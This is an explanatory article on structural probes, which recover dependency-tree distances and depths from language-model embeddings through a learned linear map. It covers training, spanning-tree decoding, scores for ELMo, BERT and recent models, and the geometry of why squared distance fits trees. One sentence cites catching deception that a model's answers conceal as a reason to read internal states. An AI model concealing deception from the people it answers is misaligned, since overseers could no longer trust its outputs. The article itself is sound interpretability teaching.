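# Structural probes: recovering syntax trees from the geometry of word embeddings

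## What a structural probe asks of a language model

A structural probe is a test for grammatical structure inside a language model. It takes the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes for the words of a sentence, applies the same linear transformation to each, and compares the distances between the transformed vectors with the distances between the words in the sentence's parse tree. Hewitt and Manning devised the test for ELMo and BERT, two English language models from 2018, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). The design has barely changed since. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) both fit the same kind of probe to large language models, one layer at a time.

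### How a model turns words into vectors

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from the words near them. Text enters the network as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Each token starts as a vector that depends on the token and, in some models, its position, so "dog" starts with much the same vector in every sentence. The network then revises the vectors in a series of steps called layers.

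In a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most current chat models, each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. The attention step adds a weighted mixture of information from the text's tokens to each token's vector. The feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately and adds the result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a token's vector at a given layer as the sum of its starting vector and everything these steps have added so far, leaving aside some rescaling. The vector for "dog" therefore gathers information about its sentence as it passes through the layers, and only the attention steps bring in information from the other words.

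A contextual embedding is the vector for a word in a given sentence at a given layer. Older word embeddings had one vector per vocabulary entry, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant a riverbank or a financial institution. Because a contextual embedding changes with the sentence and the layer, a claim about "BERT's vectors" means little unless the layer is specified. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. When a model splits a word into fragments, researchers usually average the fragments' vectors to get one vector per word at each layer.

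Models differ in how much of the sentence a vector can contain. Take the word "chased" in "A dog chased the cat".

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which uses recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. ELMo runs one network from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their outputs into one vector for each word. Half of the vector for "chased" therefore draws on "A dog chased" and the other half on "chased the cat". Together the halves cover the sentence, but neither combines the words before "chased" with the words after it. The model computes layer 0, which sits beneath the recurrent layers, from the word's spelling alone.

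BERT is a masked language model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the tokens in each text and trained the network to fill them in from the words on both sides. Attention runs in both directions at every layer, so the vector for "chased" can combine information from "dog" and "cat" from the first layer.

GPT and Llama, like most models that generate text, work from left to right. Each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, a restriction known as causal masking. The vector for "chased" can contain information about "A dog chased" but not about the cat. The vector for "A" contains information only about "A", whatever follows.

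### The sentence as a tree

Dependency grammar describes a sentence by attaching each word to one other word, its head. One word, the root, has no head. In "A dog chased the cat" the root is the verb. "Dog" attaches to "chased" as its subject and "cat" attaches to it as its object, while each article attaches to its noun:

```
        chased
       /      \
     dog      cat
      |        |
      A       the
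```

The result is a dependency tree with five words and four edges: chased–dog, chased–cat, dog–A and cat–the. Exactly one path connects any two words, and the number of edges on that path is their tree distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes it as the number of steps in a walk through the tree from one word to the other. From "A" to "the" the walk goes through "dog", "chased" and "cat", which makes four steps. Five words form ten pairs, with these distances:

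| | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **dog** | | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **chased** | | | 2 | 1 |
| **the** | | | | 1 |

A word's depth is the number of edges between it and the root. "Chased" has depth 0, "dog" and "cat" have depth 1, and "A" and "the" have depth 2.

The ten distances determine the tree's whole shape, because the pairs at distance 1 are exactly its edges. The distances don't show which end of an edge is the head, but the depths do, because the deeper of two connected words is the dependent.

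The distance between two words in the tree often differs from their distance in the sentence. "Chased" and "the" are adjacent in the sentence but two steps apart in the tree, while "chased" and "cat" share an edge despite the word between them. The difference matters for grammar. In "The dogs near the cat bark", the verb is plural because it agrees with "dogs", four words back, and not with the adjacent "cat". The verb is closer to "dogs" than to "cat" in the tree, and Hewitt and Manning cite this kind of agreement as a reason to care about the distances between all words as well as the edges.

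Linguists' trees normally also have a label (subject, object, determiner) and a direction on each edge, and tree distance discards both. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) calculates that a five-word sentence has 125 possible trees without labels or directions, and just over a billion with them. Recovering the right tree out of 125 is still an achievement, but a smaller one than "the model has learned syntax" suggests.

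The correct trees come from a treebank, a corpus of sentences that people have annotated with parses. For English, researchers usually use the *Wall Street Journal* articles in the Penn Treebank. Its annotators marked phrases, which researchers convert into dependencies before probing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used 39,832 of these sentences for training. Treebanks follow different conventions about which words attach to which, so a tree is correct only under a particular convention.

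### What a probe is meant to show

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a property from another model's vectors. The researcher fixes the language model's weights, runs the treebank's sentences through the model, and stores the vectors from one layer. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the treebank's annotations from those vectors and scores it on sentences not used in training. According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), perhaps the first such studies appeared in 2015 and examined word embeddings that do not depend on context. Work on translation systems, sentence vectors and recurrent networks soon followed. Researchers did these studies because engineers could see that the vectors helped with a task but had little idea what was in them.

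Nobody gave the language model any syntax trees. If a probe too simple to parse sentences itself can still recover the tree from the vectors of a new sentence, we can infer that the model had already encoded the tree in an accessible form.

A structural probe must be weak, because a powerful one could learn to parse by itself, and its success would then be evidence about the probe rather than the language model. The words of "A dog chased the cat", in order, already contain everything needed to parse the sentence, so a large network could learn to parse from vectors that identify only each word and its position. More generally, Hewitt and Liang argue that if the vectors lose nothing of the input, a powerful enough probe could learn any task from them, given enough training examples.

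Belinkov reports an opposing argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a vector holds. A weak probe may miss information stored in a complicated form. Both positions are reasonable, because a strong probe estimates how much information is present, whereas a weak one tests how directly it is available. For parse trees the amount is less interesting, since the plain text already determines the tree about as well as any vector could.

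One worry, even with a weak probe, is that it learned the task itself from its training data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) notes that a probe for parts of speech can memorise that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb", without using anything the vector holds about the word's role in the sentence. A probe for trees could likewise learn that "the" is close in the tree to whichever noun comes next.

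The other worry is that the probe used a correlate, something that tends to accompany syntax in ordinary text without being syntax. Meaning is an obvious candidate. Dogs often chase cats, and a probe that responded to such associations would place "dog", "chased" and "cat" close together without using grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell raise this objection, citing Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. They complain that syntactic probing had neglected such cases. Word order is a correlate too. Three of the four edges in "A dog chased the cat" join neighbouring words, so a method that only linked each word to the next would find three quarters of the tree. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same doubt about large models, where a probe may be responding to abstract structure or to heuristic and statistical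 cues.

Even a successful probe can show only that the tree is available in the vectors. The model may not use it to predict words, since, as Barez and colleagues note, a vector can hold information that no later layer draws on. Testing whether the model uses the tree requires a separate experiment.

### One map for every sentence

The structural probe tests the hypothesis that word vectors encode syntax trees in a specific way. Under this hypothesis, a single linear map, the same for all sentences, transforms the vectors so that the squared distance between any two words in a sentence equals their distance in the syntax tree. A second hypothesis is that a linear map can make the squared length of each word's vector equal the word's depth in the tree.

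A linear map replaces the numbers in a vector with weighted sums of those numbers, using the same weights for every word, so it cannot apply one rule to verbs and another to nouns. It can rotate the space, stretch it, or flatten some directions completely. Hewitt and Manning expected the flattening to matter because a word's vector has to hold many kinds of information besides the word's place in the tree, so syntax probably would not take up the whole space. The part of the space that the map keeps is called the syntactic subspace.

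For "A dog chased the cat", the hypothesis sets ten targets, one squared distance for each pair of words. After mapping, the vectors for "A" and "the" must be at a squared distance of 4, those for "dog" and "cat" at 2, and so on through the table. A sentence of twenty words has 190 targets. The map uses the same weights for every sentence, and the probe computes each distance from only the two words' vectors. The language model must therefore have already put enough information about each word's place in the tree into its vector for the distances to come out right. No real model will meet every target exactly, so in practice researchers measure how closely the best map comes.

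Left-to-right models cannot fully satisfy the hypothesis. In "The old man slept", "The" and "old" both attach to "man", so the distance between them is 2. In "The old man the boats", "old" is a noun and "man" is a verb, so "The" attaches directly to "old" and the distance is 1. In GPT or Llama, the vectors for "The" and "old" are identical in the two sentences, because the sentences differ only in later words. Any map must therefore assign both pairs the same distance. If such a model scores lower than BERT, the gap could reflect missing context as well as missing grammar. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) describes a workaround in which the text is fed in twice and the vectors are taken from the second copy, where every token has a complete copy of the text to its left.

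Earlier probes typically tested a single property, such as part of speech, word form or sentence length. On "A dog chased the cat", a part-of-speech probe gives five answers (determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun), and each can be right or wrong independently of the others. Even five correct answers do not determine a tree. "I saw the man with the telescope" has the same parts of speech whether the telescope belongs to the man or to the person looking, but the two readings have different trees. Some probes came closer to syntax. Hewitt and Manning mention one that predicted the greatest depth in a sentence's tree from a vector for the whole sentence, and another that labelled the connection between words the experimenter had already identified as connected. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to pick each word's head, but scored every choice separately, so the choices need not form a tree.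 A structural probe tests every pair of words in a sentence, and a single geometry has to fit them all.

People who want to read a model's internal states, for instance to catch deception that its answers conceal, often work with lists of features. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) points out that simply adding up features gives the same vector for a duck perched on a capybara as for a capybara perched on a duck, so the sum loses which animal is on top. Parse trees are a test case where the relations might lie in the differences between word vectors, and a treebank supplies the correct parses to check against.

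## Training the probe and reading a tree from it

Fitting a structural probe requires a language model, a treebank and a matrix of adjustable numbers. Hewitt and Manning adjusted the matrix until the distances it produced matched the treebank's as closely as possible. They then used the matrix to compute distances for new sentences and drew trees from those distances.

### From sentences to word vectors

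Training changes only the matrix and leaves the language model frozen. Researchers conventionally train on sections 2 to 21 of the Penn Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text, use section 22 for development (deciding when to stop training and which settings to keep) and test on section 23. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,700 sentences in the development part and 2,416 in the test part.

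Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of a word's fragments. They regarded BERT's scores as a lower bound because another way of combining the fragments might give higher scores. Averaging may lower scores more in a left-to-right model, where only the last fragment's vector can reflect the whole word.

Treebank text also has spaces before punctuation and special symbols for brackets, which a model has rarely seen. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* therefore feeds the model natural-looking sentences and matches its tokens to the treebank's words character by character. Each word's vector is then a weighted average of the vectors of the tokens that overlap it.

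### Fitting the matrix

The model represents the *i*-th word as a vector hᵢ of *m* numbers, and the matrix B, which has *k* rows, maps it to a vector Bhᵢ of *k* numbers. The probe predicts the tree distance between two words as the squared distance between their mapped vectors, ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖², which is the sum of the squares of the numbers in B(hᵢ − hⱼ). Hewitt and Manning used the squared distance because it worked better than the plain distance in their experiments.

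Training looks for the B that minimises this loss:

```
sum over sentences s of
    (1 / |s|²) × sum over words i, j of
        | tree distance(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |
```

The vertical bars around the difference mean that an error counts the same whether the predicted distance is too large or too small. Hewitt's essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* prints the formula without them. Training with that version can lower the loss without limit by making every predicted distance larger.

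|s| is the number of words in the sentence. A sentence of 40 words has 1,600 ordered pairs and a sentence of five has 25, so without the division the longer one would have 64 times as many terms in the sum.

The loss treats all pairs of words alike, but in a 20-word sentence only 19 of the 190 pairs are edges in the tree. The other pairs are two or more steps apart, and a probe can lower its loss by fitting their distances better without improving its trees.

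Hewitt and Manning minimised the loss with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. They used batches of 20 sentences, an initial learning rate of 0.001 and at most 40 passes through the training data. After each pass they computed the loss on the development sentences. If the loss had not reached a new minimum, they restarted the optimiser with a learning rate ten times smaller. They trained a separate probe for each layer, so BERT-large required 24 probes.

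### B as a way of measuring distance

Multiplying out the squared distance gives another view of what training finds:

```
‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ BᵀB (hᵢ − hⱼ) = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ A (hᵢ − hⱼ)
```

Here ᵀ exchanges a matrix's rows and columns, and A = BᵀB. A defines an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and distances. The ordinary dot product is the simplest example. We can therefore think of the probe as transforming the word vectors with B and measuring ordinary distances between them, or as leaving the vectors unchanged and measuring the distances defined by A.

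Suppose two words' vectors differ by (2, 5), and B keeps the first number and drops the second. The ordinary squared distance is 4 + 25 = 29, but the probe's is 4. Two words that differed only in the second number would be at distance zero under the probe. Because different vectors can be at distance zero, Hewitt and Manning point out that the probe's distance is strictly a pseudometric.

Different matrices B can yield the same A. Rotating all the mapped vectors together changes B but leaves every distance the same. The individual coordinates of the mapped space therefore have no meaning, so a comparison of two trained probes should use A or the predicted distances, not the entries of B.

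### From distances to a tree

With perfect distances, decoding would be trivial: connect every pair at distance 1. A real probe produces numbers such as 0.9 and 1.4, and connecting every pair below some threshold need not give a tree. Suppose that for "A dog chased the cat" a probe produces these squared distances (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | True tree distance | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
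| the–cat | 1 | 0.8 |
| A–dog | 1 | 0.9 |
| chased–the | 2 | 1.1 |
| dog–chased | 1 | 1.3 |
| chased–cat | 1 | 1.4 |
| all other pairs | 2 to 4 | above 2 |

Connecting every pair below 1.5 would produce five edges, one too many, with a loop through "chased", "the" and "cat". Hewitt and Manning instead computed the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm builds it by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the shortest available link to a word not yet in the tree:

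1. Start with "A". The nearest word is "dog" at 0.9, so add A–dog.
2. From "A" and "dog", the shortest link to a new word is dog–chased at 1.3.
3. "Chased" offers "the" at 1.1 and "cat" at 1.4. Add chased–the.
4. Only "cat" remains. Its link to "the" is 0.8 and its link to "chased" is 1.4, so add the–cat.

The decoded tree has the edges A–dog, dog–chased, chased–the and the–cat. It has chased–the in place of chased–cat, the edge between the verb and its object, so it forms a chain linking each word to the next. This error occurred because the probe predicted a distance of 1.1 between "chased" and "the", when the correct distance is 2. The tree would have been right if the predicted distance had been above 1.4.

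Hewitt's essay shows such errors in trees from BERT-large for sentences with more and more nouns between the subject and the verb. The subject and verb stayed close together, but some trees attached "the" to a verb, which he says no parser would do.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* uses Kruskal's algorithm, which sorts all pairs by distance and adds each one unless it would close a loop. On the example, it adds the–cat, A–dog, chased–the and dog–chased, and produces the same tree. The two algorithms can differ only when distances tie. Both depend only on the order of the distances, so doubling every prediction or taking its square root would not change the tree.

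### Depth and the direction of edges

Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe, with its own matrix B, to predict each word's depth in the tree as ‖Bhᵢ‖², the squared length of the mapped vector. These depths identify the head in each connected pair, which is the shallower word. The loss is again the absolute error, but it is divided by the number of words in the sentence because each word has one depth.

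Suppose the depth probe predicts 0.2 for "chased", 0.9 for "dog", 1.1 for "cat", 1.9 for "A" and 2.2 for "the". On the correct tree, these depths make "chased" the head of "dog" and "cat", and each noun the head of its article, so every edge points the right way. On the tree that Prim's algorithm found, they give "the" two heads ("chased" and "cat") and leave "cat" without one. The depths are in the right order, but the tree wrongly joins "chased" to "the". One remedy is to use the depth probe only to choose the root, then point every edge away from it. This always gives a valid tree, though here it makes "cat" a dependent of "the".

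Hewitt and Manning scored the two probes separately and did not report how many edges had the right direction, so their main result is about undirected trees.

### Four scores

The undirected unlabeled attachment score, or UUAS, is the share of true edges that the decoded tree contains. In the example it is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The true and decoded trees have the same number of edges, so the decoded tree has one wrong edge for every true edge it misses. Researchers exclude punctuation from the score. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* pools the edges of all sentences before dividing so that each edge has equal weight, whereas averaging sentence by sentence would give the edges of short sentences more weight.

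Distance Spearman, or DSpr, uses the distances between all pairs of words in a sentence. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely. For each word, Hewitt and Manning correlated the predicted distances to the words of the sentence with the true distances. They averaged the results over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words. This range excludes very short sentences, which are too simple, and very long ones, which are rare.

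One misplaced word can affect DSpr and UUAS differently. In the true tree, "dog" and "cat" are one step from "chased", while "A" and "the" are two steps away. The invented predictions order the four words as "the", "dog", "cat", "A". The correlation between these rankings is 0, even though three quarters of the predicted tree's edges are right. Five words are too few for a stable correlation, so the example only illustrates how the scores can differ.

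The depth probe has two scores of its own. Root accuracy is the share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root. Norm Spearman, or NSpr, is the correlation between predicted and true depths, averaged in the same way as DSpr.

### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning reported these scores on the Penn Treebank's test sentences:

| Model and layer | UUAS | DSpr | Root accuracy | NSpr |
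|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The best baseline, an untrained network, reached a UUAS of 59.8. A UUAS of 82.5 means that a sentence with 19 scored edges has between three and four wrong on average. The trees are far better than the baselines' but not good enough to replace a parser. Hewitt and Manning developed their hypotheses while studying recurrent models like ELMo and applied them to BERT without modification, so BERT's higher scores don't come from designing the test around it.

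Scores peak near the middle of each model, at layer 1 of ELMo (whose layers are numbered 0 to 2), layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base, and layers 15 and 16 of 24 in BERT-large. In BERT-large, layer 15 has the highest UUAS, while layer 16 is best on the other three scores. Middle layers plausibly do best because early layers have incorporated little context from the rest of the sentence, while the last layers have to prepare the prediction of a particular word.

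These probes used a square B, which can keep every direction of the space. Hewitt and Manning then limited B to *k* rows, which caps its rank, the number of independent directions it can keep, at *k*. UUAS stopped improving once *k* reached 64 or 128. The models they tested needed roughly the same rank, which they found curious but did not explain. For BERT-large, 64 directions are about 6% of the 1,024 available.

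The limit also makes the probe much smaller. B has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 parameters at full rank, but only 65,536 at rank 64. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* counts 800,466 scored edges in the training sentences, which is fewer than the parameters at full rank, although the loss uses all word pairs, which are far more numerous. A smaller probe has less capacity to learn the task itself, so a good score at rank 64 is better evidence about the language model than the same score at full rank.

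Hewitt and Manning concluded that ELMo and BERT embed entire syntax trees in their vector geometry. "Entire" means that the test covers every pair of words, not that it recovers the trees perfectly. They also held that capturing most aspects of the treebank's annotation scheme implies an understanding of English syntactic structure, which is a stronger claim than the scores alone support.

Hewitt and Manning expected a deep network trained as a probe to parse more accurately than theirs, and said they were testing one very strict hypothesis, not syntactic knowledge in general. Hewitt adds in his essay that a probe can only show whether a model encodes syntax in a form that the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned syntax.

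### Using the recipe on recent models

The same loss works for any model whose internal vectors are available, which in practice means open models. The settings vary more than the shared name suggests:

| Study | Training trees | Batch size, initial learning rate, maximum passes | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | Penn Treebank | 20, 0.001, 40 | all, best shown |
| *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* | English Web Treebank | 200, 0.005, 30 | 16 |
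| Agarwal and colleagues | Penn Treebank, parsed automatically | 32, 0.0001, 300 | best on test set |
| *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* | English Web Treebank | 256, 0.001, 100 | all |
| *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* | Penn Treebank | 20, 0.001, 40 | best on development set |

Agarwal and colleagues, who probed 32 open models, replaced the treebank's trees with the output of Stanza, an automatic parser that follows Universal Dependencies. This approach works with any text and any annotation scheme that has a parser, but the parser's mistakes count as correct, so UUAS measures agreement with Stanza. The English Web Treebank has hand-annotated Universal Dependencies trees, but it is smaller. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* used 11,827 of its training sentences after removing those with web or email addresses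 and those whose words could not be matched to the model's tokens.

Agarwal and colleagues also subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from its vector at the layer under study, to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. This leaves what the layers have added. The subtraction can't remove word identity completely, because what the layers add also depends on the word.

Researchers agree less about which layer to probe. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* fixed layer 16 in advance for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, based on earlier work. Agarwal and colleagues trained a probe on every layer and kept the one with the best test score, which for most models was in the first half of the network. Choosing the best of several dozen layers on the test set makes that layer's score slightly too high. This matters less for Agarwal and colleagues because they then used the chosen probes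 on different sentences.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* probes vectors taken after each layer and between its attention and feed-forward steps. BERT-base peaked between layers 7 and 8, with a UUAS of 81.5 on the development sentences. GPT-J, a much larger model with 6 billion parameters, reached 78.3 at layer 8 of 28. The models differ in more than size, since GPT-J reads left to right and its vectors contain no information from later words.

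*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* calls it opportunistic to report only the peak layer, particularly when different effects peak in different layers. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) supports this objection. It adds parse information to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and uses 3,000 Penn Treebank trees to probe every layer of the original and modified models under the same settings. UUAS rose mainly in the lower and upper layers, so comparing only the peaks near the middle could have missed the improvement.

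Scores from different setups are not comparable. The 13 Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* peaked at a UUAS of 56 to 67 and a DSpr of 0.65 to 0.76. The text, annotation scheme and amount of training data all differ from Hewitt and Manning's, so these lower scores don't show that the models encode less syntax than BERT did in 2018. A fair comparison would train every model's probe on the same trees.

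The probe's rank also needs to be chosen carefully. Both 2026 studies that fitted probes to several model families used rank 64, while Agarwal and colleagues used 256. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so a rank-64 probe for it has 262,144 parameters and a rank-256 probe has 1,048,576, as many as the full-rank probe for BERT-large. Hewitt and Manning found their plateau on vectors of 768 and 1,024 numbers, so 64 is a sensible default for larger models but not an established limit.

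## Why squared distance fits a tree

Hewitt and Manning left open why squared distance worked better than plain distance. They suspected that the reason was the gradients of the loss, or how easily each function can match a tree's exact distances. Taking square roots after training would not change the scores, so the advantage must come from training, where the loss penalizes any deviation from the exact distances. Squared distances can match the distances in every tree exactly, which plain distances cannot do for most trees.

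### A root with three children

If a root R has three children, C₁, C₂ and C₃, each child is one step from R and two steps from each of the others. Suppose we could place all four nodes in Euclidean space (ordinary flat space, with any number of dimensions) so that straight-line distance equals tree distance.

The path from C₁ to C₂ through R has length 1 + 1 = 2, which is also the straight-line distance from C₁ to C₂. R must therefore lie on the line segment between them, and because it is 1 away from each, it is their midpoint. By the same argument, R is the midpoint between C₁ and C₃. But only one point lies directly opposite C₁ at distance 1 from R, so C₂ and C₃ must be the same point, which is a contradiction because they should be 2 apart. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives this proof.

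Every tree in which some word has three or more neighbours contains this pattern, so only chains have an exact embedding with plain distance. "A dog chased the cat" is a chain, and its words fit on a line at positions 1 to 5 in the order A, dog, chased, cat, the. Adding "yesterday" gives "chased" a third dependent, so the longer sentence has no exact embedding. Most longer sentences also branch somewhere.

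### The Pythagorean embedding

Coenen and colleagues call a placement in which squared distance equals tree distance a Pythagorean embedding, and show how to build one for any tree. Put the root at the origin. Give each edge its own step of length 1, at right angles to the steps of all other edges. Then place each word at its head's position plus the step for the edge between them. With e₁ to e₄ as the four steps, the example looks like this:

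| Word | Position | Coordinates | Squared length | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| dog | e₁ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| cat | e₂ | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A | e₁ + e₃ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| the | e₂ + e₄ | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Subtracting "the" from "A" gives (1, −1, 1, −1), whose squared length is 4, the correct tree distance. For "dog" and "cat" the difference is (1, −1, 0, 0), which gives 2. In any tree embedded this way, a path of *m* edges consists of *m* perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between its ends is *m*.

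The squared lengths equal the depths only because the root is at the origin. Adding the same vector to every word's vector would change the lengths but not the distances between them. A matrix that produces perfect distances therefore need not produce correct depths.

Kádár, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Dependency parsing with structure preserving embeddings*, prove the converse: if the squared distances are exact, the edges must be perpendicular unit steps. The angles follow from the distances. For the two article edges in the example:

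```
(A − dog) · (the − cat)
    = ½ × (‖A − cat‖² + ‖dog − the‖² − ‖A − the‖² − ‖dog − cat‖²)
    = ½ × (3 + 3 − 4 − 2)
    = 0
```

A dot product of zero means a right angle, so all exact embeddings of a tree have the same shape and differ only by rotation, reflection or translation.

Biologists had already found this geometry in evolutionary trees. In *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings*, Layer and Rhodes (2016) credit the observation to a 2011 paper by de Vienne and colleagues. The justification in that paper had a gap, and Layer and Rhodes give an elementary proof that also covers trees whose edges have different lengths. An edge of length *w* becomes a step of length √*w*, and squared distances still add up along every path.

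### Other powers and other distances

Coenen and colleagues prove that for every power *p* below 2, some tree has no exact embedding. Their proof uses a star, which is a root with *k* children and no other nodes. If the root is at the origin, the children are at *k* vectors of length 1. Any two children are two steps apart in the tree, so the distance between their vectors, raised to the power *p*, must equal 2. The squared distance must then be 2^(2/*p*), which is more than 2 whenever *p* is below 2.

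That many unit vectors can't all be so far apart. The squared length of the sum of the *k* vectors is at least zero, and it equals *k* plus the dot products of all *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. The average dot product is therefore at least −1/(*k* − 1), and some pair's dot product is at least the average. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their dot product, so for that pair it is at most 2 + 2/(*k* − 1). As *k* grows, this limit shrinks towards 2 and eventually falls below the squared distance that the power *p* requires.

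For plain distance, the required value is 4 but the limit with three children is 3, so the embedding is impossible, as proved above. A power of 1.5 fails at five children, and a power of 1.9 doesn't fail until there are 28. Few words have 28 dependents, but these counts are for stars, and other tree shapes may fail sooner.

Powers above 2 also work for trees, because Schoenberg proved in 1937 that a set of points with an exact embedding at one power also has one at every higher power. Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting shapes. Trees are special because a power of 2 is enough for a tree of any size. For an arbitrary set of *n* points, *Neural Spacetimes for DAG Representation Learning* (2024) uses a guarantee in which the power depends on *n* and is about 6 for five points and 27 for twenty.

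L1 distance is an alternative to squared distance. It is the sum of the absolute differences between two words' coordinates, and for "A" and "the" in the table of coordinates it is also 4. Kádár and colleagues show that rotating any Pythagorean embedding to line its edges up with the axes makes the L1 distances exact too. They trained parsers whose only evidence for an edge was the distance between word vectors. On the development part of the English Web Treebank, L1 did better than squared distance with all four losses they tried. With the loss that structural probes use, the parser found the right head for 90.5% of words using L1 and 90.3% using squared distance. With a cross-entropy loss, the figures were 91.8% and 86.8%.

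The vectors in these parsers could adapt during training to whichever distance was used, but a probe's input vectors are already fixed, so the result may not carry over to probing. L1 distance also changes when the space rotates, so a probe based on it would have to learn the right axes. Squared distance doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

### Edges in random directions

An exact embedding requires perpendicular edges, which a network seems unlikely to arrange perfectly. Coenen and colleagues show that random edges are enough for an approximate embedding, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their random branch embedding places each word at its head's position plus a random vector. The construction is local because, besides the random vector, it uses only the head's position to place a word.

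Each step consists of *d* independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*, written N(0, I/*d*), so its squared length averages 1. For two words *m* edges apart, the spread of the squared distance follows from the variance of a squared normal variable:

```
difference        = ±v₁ ± v₂ ± … ± vₘ             each v drawn from N(0, I/d)
                  = one draw from N(0, (m/d) I)
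squared length    = (m/d) × (z₁² + … + z_d²)      each z drawn from N(0, 1)

each z² has mean 1 and variance 2, so

mean              = (m/d) × d     = m
variance          = (m/d)² × 2d   = 2m²/d
standard deviation                = m√(2/d)
```

Coenen and colleagues print the standard deviation as √(*m*/2*k*) without defining *k* in the theorem. If *k* stands for the number of dimensions, their expression is too small by a factor of 2√*m*, which is 4 for words four steps apart. The correct values are:

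| Tree distance (the mean) | Standard deviation, d = 64 | Standard deviation, d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 0.44 |

The error is proportional to the distance, at about 18% in 64 dimensions and 4% in 1,024. Long distances are therefore quite unreliable in 64 dimensions, but the edges are still reliable. The decoded tree would join "chased" to "the" instead of to "cat" only if the dot product of the steps chased–cat and cat–the were below about −0.5. In 64 dimensions the dot product has a standard deviation of 0.125, so −0.5 is about four standard deviations from zero. Random directions would give almost perfect trees. The probe on BERT-large missed more than a sixth of the edges, so most of its errors must have some other cause.

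### How many dimensions a sentence needs

A tree of *n* words has *n* − 1 edges, and representing each edge as a step perpendicular to all the others takes *n* − 1 dimensions. Layer and Rhodes prove that the embedded points always span exactly this many dimensions. A probe of rank 64 can therefore be exact for sentences of up to 65 words, but can only approximate longer ones. Different sentences can reuse the same 64 dimensions because only edges within the same sentence have to be perpendicular.

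This limit affects few sentences. Hewitt and Manning's distance correlation covers sentences of up to 50 words, which need 49 dimensions. The limit may also explain why the models they tested needed roughly the same rank, since the number of dimensions needed depends on sentence length, not model size. Similarly, in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) found that their probe, which also recovers the type of each edge, did best at around 128 dimensions on Llama-2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. But none of these embeddings is exact, so the theorem doesn't predict where accuracy should level off, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

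L1 distance can fit a tree in fewer dimensions. According to *Isometric Embeddings of Finite Metric Trees* (2020), a tree has an exact L1 embedding in *n* dimensions if and only if it has at most 2*n* leaves. A sentence of 20 words has at most 19 leaves, so ten dimensions are always enough, compared with 19 for squared distance.

### How real embeddings depart from the ideal

Coenen and colleagues compared BERT-large with the ideal by applying Hewitt and Manning's matrix to its layer-16 vectors for Penn Treebank sentences. In two-dimensional projections, the resulting trees looked much like exact embeddings and random branch embeddings of the same trees, and did not look like points placed at random. Their measurements of edge length are more informative, because a two-dimensional resemblance is weak evidence about a shape that needs many more dimensions.

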